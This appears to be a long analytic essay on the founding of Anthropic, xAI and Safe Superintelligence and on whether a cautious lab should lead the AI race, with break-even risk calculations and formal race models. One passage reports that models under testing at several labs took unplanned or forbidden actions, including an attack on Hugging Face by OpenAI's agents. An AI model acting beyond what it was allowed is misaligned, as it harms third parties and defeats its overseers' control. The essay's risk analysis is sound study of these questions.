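Musk started another lab five years after leaving OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The same month he registered xAI in Nevada. The two acts can be consistent, since someone can want a common rule and still compete without one. But xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped its rivals and given Musk half a year to catch up.

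Musk never seriously tried unilateral restraint. In July 2024, while xAI was expanding its computing power, he argued that its "fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company", Fortune (2024) reports. It had soon bought 100,000 Nvidia chips, with ten times the computing power used to train its previous model. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and despite Musk's distrust of other labs, it has had a deal since May 2026 to let Anthropic use one of its data centres.

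Sutskever's route was closer to the Amodeis'. He voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and within days most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. He then said he regretted his part in the removal and signed their letter demanding Altman's return. Altman came back under a new board. When Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence. Farewell statements are poor evidence of motive, since Dario Amodei's in 2020 had been just as warm.

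Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to avoid the pressures he had seen at OpenAI. Its only goal and only product would be a safe system far more capable than people, and it would sell nothing until that system was built. Having no customers to serve also let the company use more of its computing for research. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had raised $3 billion, and that its gap in research computing with larger labs was smaller than it looked because those labs spend so much on serving customers.

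In the same interview he said the plan might change, because reaching superintelligence could take a long time and there was value in letting the public see powerful AI in use. By mid-2026 the company still had nothing on the market, so the plan had lasted two years. Its hardest test would come if investors grew impatient or a rival seemed about to reach superintelligence first, and neither has happened. Because the company releases nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its systems are any safer than those of other labs.

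### When dissent becomes a new company

Each of these founders tried to change who was in charge of OpenAI before starting his own lab. Musk asked for control in 2017, Amodei wanted to report to the board in 2020, and Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023. Colleagues can compromise on how many months to test a model, but it is much harder to compromise on whether the chief executive is trustworthy, because any deal depends on him keeping it. Amodei already believed that Altman had broken one such deal, so he had little reason to rely on a new promise.

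The Amodeis also took enough people with them to run a lab. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported at least eleven former OpenAI staff, including the siblings, while Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), refers to seven co-founders. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, Tom Brown had led research engineering at OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a physicist, had consulted there. Chris Olah specialised in what happens inside neural networks, Jack Clark knew policy, and Daniela Amodei had run teams and recruitment. The group already knew how to work together, whereas a researcher leaving alone would have had to find such people one at a time.

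Anthropic's founders could not take OpenAI's models or chips, but they did not need them because the crucial knowledge was in their heads and partly in published papers. California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. Scaling laws made the founders' knowledge easier to sell to investors, because a team that understands them can do a series of small, cheap training runs and then estimate what the next $100 million will buy. Anthropic's 2021 announcement listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier work.

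The same freedom to leave can also protect an incumbent's chief executive. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They could make that threat because a rich company would pay them and, like the Amodeis' group in 2020, they could easily move. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it would have been left with almost no staff. In Silicon Valley a lab's staff can therefore overrule its directors, which weakens any plan to make a lab safe by improving its board.

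After removing Altman, OpenAI's directors briefly considered reuniting with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that he opposed it. The talks ended without a deal. Each new lab gains its own investors and employee shareholders, who after a few years have good reasons to prevent a reunion.

Several well-known researchers started labs in late 2025 and 2026, but they publicly gave mostly technical reasons. The prominent safety resignations of 2026 came from Anthropic. The State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", and that a second researcher, Jacob Coxon, insisted in September that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". Distrust alone has evidently not been enough to produce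 new safety-motivated labs, perhaps partly because people who lose faith in OpenAI have been able to go to Anthropic since 2021.

### Leaving without starting a competitor

Jan Leike tried to work on safety from inside OpenAI, and his career is a rough test of what staying might have achieved. He joined from DeepMind in early 2021, just after the Amodeis left, when new recruits from the AI safety movement were refilling OpenAI's safety teams, as Hao describes. He had some success in 2023, when OpenAI made him and Sutskever joint heads of a new team on controlling future systems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. He resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Newsio's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024) reports.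 He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Leike's move added no competitor, so it gave the other labs less reason to hurry than a new company would have. But it strengthened one of OpenAI's main rivals and left OpenAI with fewer people willing to argue his case. If enough safety researchers make the same choice, they may end up concentrated at the lab that least needs persuading. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI employee who lost confidence in the company, resigned in 2024 and went on to run a small nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. The nonprofit can criticise every lab, though it has no staff inside any of them.

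Paul Christiano is the closest comparison to Anthropic's founders. He led OpenAI's work on making language models follow people's intentions, and left in January 2021, the month Anthropic began. He said he wanted to do more theoretical research, and he did not accuse anybody. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and by 2023 its staff were testing early versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. Neither company would readily have given a rival this early access. But the center needed the labs' permission, and it could not delay a release if they disliked its findings.

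In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched LawZero, a nonprofit. It is developing what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Other developers could use it to check what their agents were about to do and block actions it judged too likely to cause harm. LawZero does not sell a rival chatbot, so it puts little commercial pressure on anyone. It started with about $30 million from donors, among them Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Those three were also among Anthropic's first backers, but the money they and the other donors gave LawZero is far less than a leading model costs.

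Dario Amodei told TIME that he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations "to become more like us", as quoted in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). A nonprofit can offer advice and tests, but companies are more likely to copy a rival that takes their customers and staff. However, such a rival also has to keep up with the companies it wants to influence.

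## The argument that a cautious lab must be in the lead

To keep up, a careful lab has to build the technology its founders fear. Anthropic's leaders have defended this choice at greater length than anyone else, mainly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), released the month Claude went on sale, and in two essays that Dario Amodei published in autumn 2026. None of these texts sets out the whole argument step by step, but together with the writing of a few allies they contain five premises.

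1. Companies will build advanced AI soon, whether or not careful people take part. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected to happen.
2. The risk depends on who builds it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small.
3. Useful safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic called this a major reason for its existence.
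4. A lead buys time for precautions. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, made this case in his 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*.
5. The leader will spend that time on precautions. Dario Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

If AI is coming regardless and it matters who builds it, careful people have a reason to take part. The claim about research gives them a reason to have a large model even if they never lead. Only the claims about time give them a reason to be ahead. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika.

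### Whether AI is coming anyway

Altman relied on this premise when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015, and Anthropic gave it more support in 2023. The company pointed out that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and expected it to grow roughly a thousandfold over the next five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10 percent. This was good evidence that progress would be fast, but the work of Anthropic's founders on scaling laws and GPT-3 had helped cause the trend they described.

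Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, made a general objection to this argument in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Societies have slowed other valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, because of concerns about safety or ethics.

Believing that AI is inevitable can help make it so. Investors fund a lab and researchers join it because they think others will build AI anyway, and the new lab then gives the next founders more evidence that AI is coming. Concern about Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and concern about OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. Each lab can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would not stop AI, even if all of them withdrawing together would delay it by years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,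 adds that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

People often reply that the labs are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. Suppose one side has agreed to stop, and the other is deciding whether to build anyway. Let p be the chance that the builder loses control of its AI, W the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster. Building is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so p must be below W/(W + D). If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the limit is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10 percent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so if they think a disaster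 is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, neither would gain by building once the other had truly stopped. But it is hard to be sure that the other side has stopped, and somebody who thinks the risk is 2 percent would probably build regardless.

Anthropic's defenders can accept all this and still answer that one lab cannot make the others stop. Scott Alexander, whose essay had made OpenAI's founders reconsider openness in 2016, argued in 2026 against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably will not happen. He believes that without one, humanity's chances depend partly on having people who understand the danger inside the leading companies, and that a campaign to make them quit would give up that advantage. Mowshowitz replies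 that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who resign publicly clearly do raise the alarm.

Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and government reactions give some support to the claim that it is infeasible. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

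This argument is much stronger for 2026 than for the years when the labs were founded. If Anthropic closed today, OpenAI and Google would continue with models about as capable as Anthropic's. In January 2021, far fewer companies were trying to build such systems. Anyone who uses the race of 2026 to justify Anthropic's founding may be citing something the founding helped cause.

Even if AI is certain to arrive, the date may not be fixed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, founding a lab did serious harm if it brought those capabilities forward by a year, and the benefits of founding it have to outweigh that harm.

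### Whether the builder changes the risk

Amodei objects to treating the chance of an AI disaster as fixed. He points out that a criminal's chance of getting help from AI with a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is hard to dispute for existing systems.

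For much stronger systems, how much it matters who builds them depends on how difficult AI safety turns out to be. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, so even a fairly careless lab would probably avoid catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so a careful lab would also fail unless it recognised the problem and persuaded the world to stop. Who builds the system matters most in the intermediate case, where catastrophe is plausible but enough effort can prevent it. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks its methods can solve the problem, while someone who thinks the problem goes well beyond those methods will find everyone's prospects grim.

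Events in 2026 give some reason to think the labs differ less than Anthropic's founders hoped. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under testing took actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei says the other incidents, including Anthropic's, were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The difference may reflect greater care, but there are too few incidents to distinguish care from luck, and Amodei is comparing his own company with its main competitor.

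### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic argues for working on the largest models partly because some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability. A model that cannot make a plan, for example, cannot carry out a planned deception. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the results. This is useless if the model is a poor critic. Researchers also need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence.

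The company added that access to another developer's model through an API, the connection ordinary business customers use, would not be enough. Researchers need the model itself to study its internal workings or retrain it.

This is a strong argument for some research, but a good deal of Anthropic's own research used small models. By 2023 its staff had studied the internal workings of small language models and found a mechanism that seems to explain much of how they learn from examples in a prompt. The company also planned to deliberately train dangerous traits into small models so that it could study them safely. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm, so a frontier model would be a disadvantage for that work.

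Researchers can also study strong models without working for a company that sells them. Some developers publish models for anyone to download and retrain, although the best of these usually trail the frontier. Labs can give selected outsiders deeper access. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Because outsiders get only the access a lab allows, a founder in 2021 could reasonably expect to learn more from his own model.

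Safety research does not require a lab to be first or to sell anything. Anthropic kept its first Claude model for research until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Some early investors and staff apparently expected this policy to last. A critic claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders gave these investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. However, a lab that wants to keep studying strong models has to pay for the next one, and it can hardly do that for long without customers.

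Safety research can also help a lab compete. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models do what people want, which is a safety goal and also makes a chatbot worth paying for. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people disagreed about whether this was "really" safety research, and insisted that it was. It also admitted that safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

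Amodei's September 2026 essay weakens the argument as applied to Anthropic's early years. He wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. If so, safety researchers gained less from having frontier models in 2023 than Anthropic suggested at the time, and Anthropic learned little in return for any speeding up of its rivals.

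A defender can answer that nobody can build a capable lab in a short time once the models become worth studying. In 2023 Anthropic said it wanted an organisation that could quickly put new safety research into real systems, and such an organisation takes years to build. This is a good reply, but it treats Anthropic's early years mainly as preparation, so their value depends on how the company uses its position now that the models are strong.

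### What happens to a lead when a lab uses it

Karnofsky's 2022 essay compares AI development to a race through a minefield, in which everyone wants to be ahead but anyone who steps on a mine can harm all the others. A cautious lab in the lead could look for a safe way to develop AI and warn the others. Once it had safe AI systems, it could also use them to protect people from the systems of less careful developers. But its rivals would keep advancing while it worked on safety.

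Anthropic lost ground by holding back its first Claude model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and had the public's attention by the time Claude went on sale.

According to Amodei, the top American labs are usually only a few months apart, and they are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese developers. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI does not slow down. Two six-week delays would use up that lead, and any further delay would put Anthropic behind.

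A cautious lab could rebuild its lead by improving its models faster than its rivals do, but it is supposed to resist doing that. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI itself. Amodei thinks a leading lab can do more to pull others towards safety, but he concedes that being ahead also "accelerates the field".

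Amodei's figures for Anthropic's restraint show a large gap between how much one lab can hold back and how much restraint he thinks the world needs. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that developers will go through six more generations of models before AI is beyond their control. The waits would then total 84 days, which Häggström finds absurdly little.

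Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every lab, but Häggström says Amodei will not adopt one without guarantees that competitors will do the same. On the same assumption of six generations, the longer wait would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That falls within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, whereas 84 days is about as long as the lead he says an American lab can have. Six generations is a guess, and labs could make progress by other means during each wait, so both figures are probably too high. Still, it seems that a common rule could add several times as much delay as a lab can manage on its own.

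A leading lab can therefore gain enough time only if its lead is much longer than labs have had so far, or if its rivals slow down too. A much longer lead might come from using AI to do AI research, but then the lab would have to move fastest during the period that Amodei considers most dangerous. Such a lead would also give one company the kind of dominance that OpenAI's founders feared Google would have.

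If all the American labs slowed down together, none would have to fall behind the others, and they could use some of their shared lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is at most about a year, so the labs would have to use all of it to get even the lower end of the time he wants. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. He hopes restrictions on chip sales to China will ease this conflict by lengthening the American lead, and he also seeks an agreement with the Chinese government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government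 support.

A common rule would also make it less important for the careful lab to be in front, because the rule would bind a careless leader too. The careful lab could make such a rule easier to pass, for instance by showing that a company can afford to follow it. Amodei accepts that a lab in second place can still influence its rivals, though less strongly. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could pursue its race to the top, in which it hopes to push competitors to match its safety practices, without trying to lead in capability. Others at Anthropic may disagree. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

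### Whether the leader would choose caution

Matuschak complains that Anthropic's 2023 post never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders or employees, all of whom he expects to face enormous pressure to accelerate. The company also did not explain why other labs would take notice of the safety work it published. These are serious omissions, since the plan requires people who own a growing share of a valuable company to be willing to slow it down.

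Cautious labs have sometimes delayed releases despite competition. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Amodei called the decision painful. The delay of late 2026 is at least six times as long, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent the day he announced it. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

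Amodei and Calvin have each listed things Anthropic has done, and Mowshowitz discusses both lists. Amodei mentions strict filters on biological questions, a delay to a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin mentions about $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. The two lists are compatible, because a company can accept a week's delay or give up a market and still be trying to move faster overall. The claim that a leader will use its lead to be cautious is about its overall speed.

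Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the industry should not be allowed to police itself, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

A leading lab also has to recognise when caution is needed. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would find this out in time. Anthropic itself warned in a 2023 post that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A well-meaning leader could therefore keep its lead while waiting for a warning that came too late to act on.

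### When adding a cautious lab lowers the risk

A simple calculation shows how strong these premises have to be. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent if an incumbent is the first to build advanced AI and 15 percent if the entrant is. Let q be the entrant's chance of being first. Suppose also that its entry adds d percentage points of risk whoever wins, perhaps because every lab tests less when it has one more competitor. Without the entrant the risk is 30 percent. With it, the risk in percent is:

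15q + 30(1 − q) + d = 30 − 15q + d

Entry therefore lowers the risk only if 15q is greater than d. If the entrant has a one-in-four chance of winning, d must be below 3.75 points. The total risk then falls from 30 to 28.25 percent if d is 2 points, but rises to 31.25 percent if d is 5 points.

The table gives the largest increase in risk that leaves the world no worse off, for different values of q and of the gap between the two labs.

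| Gap in risk between incumbent and entrant | q = 1/10 | q = 1/4 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |
| 15 points | 1.5 points | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 25 points | 2.5 points | 6.25 points | 12.5 points |

A founder who overestimates both the gap and the chance of winning by a factor of two will overestimate the limit by a factor of four. The gap also has to be an average across the possible levels of difficulty of AI safety. If care matters only in Anthropic's intermediate scenario, and that scenario has a 50% chance of being true, an average gap of 15 points requires a gap of 30 points within it.

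The limit on d depends on which incumbent the entrant takes its chance of winning from. Suppose two incumbents are equally likely to win, one carrying a 20 percent risk and the other 40 percent, so the average is still 30. If the entrant's one-in-four chance comes entirely from the riskier incumbent, the limit is 6.25 points. If it comes entirely from the safer one, the limit is 1.25. The entrant may also recruit an incumbent's most careful staff. In the simpler example, if their departure raises the incumbent's risk from 30 to 32 percent, the average risk rises by 1.5 points and the limit falls from 3.75 to 2.25.

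All of this assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both labs eventually build advanced AI and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85), or 40.5 percent. Entry then makes the world more dangerous even if d is zero. Amodei would answer that carefully built AI can defend people against AI that others built carelessly. If he is right, the careful lab reduces the risk from the other system, but nobody knows by how much.

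Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Market position gives some idea of q, but the company with the best product today may not be the first to build a much stronger system, and in 2021 Anthropic's founders had no product. Estimates of the catastrophe risks are judgements about systems that do not exist yet, and founders who have just left a lab in anger will probably overestimate how much safer their own will be. Finding d would require knowing how the incumbents would have behaved without the entrant. The value of d probably also rises with q, since a lab that spends more to win gives its rivals more reason to hurry.

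The value of d could also be negative. If an entrant makes its rivals more careful, its founding can lower the risk even if it has no chance of winning. Amodei now puts most weight on this possibility. He says Anthropic's purpose is to spread responsible practices through the industry, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The condition that would justify founding a lab does not settle whether an existing one should close. Anthropic's chance of being first is surely higher now than in 2021, and closing it would not take back the techniques and investment that its success has encouraged. Someone could therefore consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it would be another. But if a company worth more than a trillion dollars closed because it considered its own product too dangerous, governments and other labs might take the danger much more seriously,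 whereas nobody would have noticed if seven researchers had decided not to start a company in 2021.

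## What formal models say about adding a competitor

The break-even condition depends on d, the risk that a new lab adds by making the whole field hurry. Nobody has measured d, but economists and philosophers have tried to derive it from incentives. They specify what each lab wants and what it can choose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. These models can show which assumptions make a new competitor dangerous, but not whether those assumptions are true. Most of the numbers below are the modellers' assumptions or follow from them.

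### Why an extra team takes fewer precautions

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

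A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, so μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, a large advantage if μ is 0.5 and a small one if μ is 10.

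In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it will now cause a disaster slightly more often in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

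s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. An extra team makes every team less likely to win, so each expects its own carelessness to cause a disaster less often, while a higher score raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk to catch up. This formalizes the claim that a larger lead lets a team be more cautious. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so adding a third team shortens it by a quarter.

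The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when enmity is one half.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 55.6% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 53.1% | 15.7% | 22.3% |

When capabilities are public, an extra team always raises the risk. When teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, an extra team raises the risk unless skill matters so much that even the larger group would take full precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can lower the risk. With enmity at one half, a third team raises the risk if μ, the importance of skill, is below about 2.7 and lowers it if μ is higher, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against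 two others. If enmity is below one seventh, the formula implies that a third team lowers the risk whatever the value of μ.

Lower enmity (e), meaning less dislike of a rival's success, reduces the risk in all three cases. OpenAI's founders, who feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, would have had a high e, because they worried about a DeepMind AI that worked perfectly. Someone who fears only that a rival will lose control of its AI has an e near zero, because they would be glad to see the rival succeed safely. By this reasoning, founding a lab out of fear of concentrated power adds a team and also raises enmity.

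Labs could lower enmity by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If each firm pledges half of such profits and regards the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 44 percent. A leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5 would then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72. Altman's 2015 plan for a foundation to own OpenAI's technology on the world's behalf was similar, but the windfall clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

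The Oxford model assumes that all teams want the same things and make the same calculation, so it cannot include an unusually careful team. It can help to estimate d but cannot show what a founder hopes to gain by being safer than the incumbent.

### From two labs to four

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) gives numerical results from a more detailed model of a race. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, acknowledges using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. It chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

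Gan assumes that using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous, and that safety knowledge grows each month and reduces both dangers. Labs that delay therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the danger more than the extra time raises it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

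Call the reduction in accumulated danger when every lab takes one more month the value of a month. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if that value reaches a hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here N is the number of labs and r is the rate at which they discount later income, 0.25 percent a month. Π (capital pi) is the commercial prize for the winner, and B is what each lab is worth without the prize, as long as there is no catastrophe. Gan sets Π at three times B. κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. It is 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

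With three labs, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent to a lab, with 0.25 percent coming from earlier income and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together. It will therefore wait a month only if a month's delay by all three would be worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Adding another lab raises this threshold because each lab's share of the danger shrinks and there is one more rival from which to take the prize.

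| Labs | Discounting, Nr | Contest for the prize | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | none | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

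With four labs, each already spends everything on capability except the fixed 5 percent for safety, so adding a fifth changes nothing. With only one lab, the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule, because a lone lab has no rival to beat and bears all the danger it creates to its own value. In this model, the second lab does far more damage than any later one, so OpenAI's founding would be the most harmful if Google had really been alone in 2015. But the lone lab is careful only because Gan assumes that it is patient and would lose everything in a catastrophe.

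These scenarios assume identical labs, and the figures in the row for three labs are largely assumptions too. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing on capability, and chose κ to produce that split. The other rows depend on this choice. If early arrival mattered half as much, three labs would take 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent, which is lower than the main scenario's figure for two labs. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule would shrink from 69 points to 21.

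The effect of extra labs also weakens under a different assumption about danger. In the main scenario, Gan divides a given amount of danger among however many labs there are, so each lab becomes less dangerous whenever another joins. The alternative gives every lab the same danger regardless of how many others exist, fixed at one third of the total for three labs. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

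and works out at 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A third lab now raises the hurdle by less than one point instead of more than three, and a fourth lowers it. Total risk still rises with each lab from one to five in the cases that Gan calculates, because there are more places for something to go wrong. The claim that each lab hurries more when another joins is therefore less secure than the claim that more labs mean more risk.

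### Comparing the third lab with the break-even condition

In the main scenario, a third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, well above 12.5, the highest break-even figure in the table. If the third lab has a one-in-three chance of being first, it would have to be 66 points safer than the incumbents to break even, since 22 times three is 66. That is impossible because the risk without the third lab is 53 percent. A fourth lab adds 6 points, and with a one-in-four chance of being first, it could make up for that by being 24 points safer.

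The comparison is rough because the two calculations count different things. The 22 points include the danger from the third lab's own racing, because all the labs in the model are identical, and a careful entrant would add less. Gan also counts a catastrophe at any lab, while the break-even condition counts only one at the winning lab. All the labs in the model are present when the takeoff period begins, but the founders in 2015 and 2021 entered years earlier, and someone else might have taken their place if they had stayed out.

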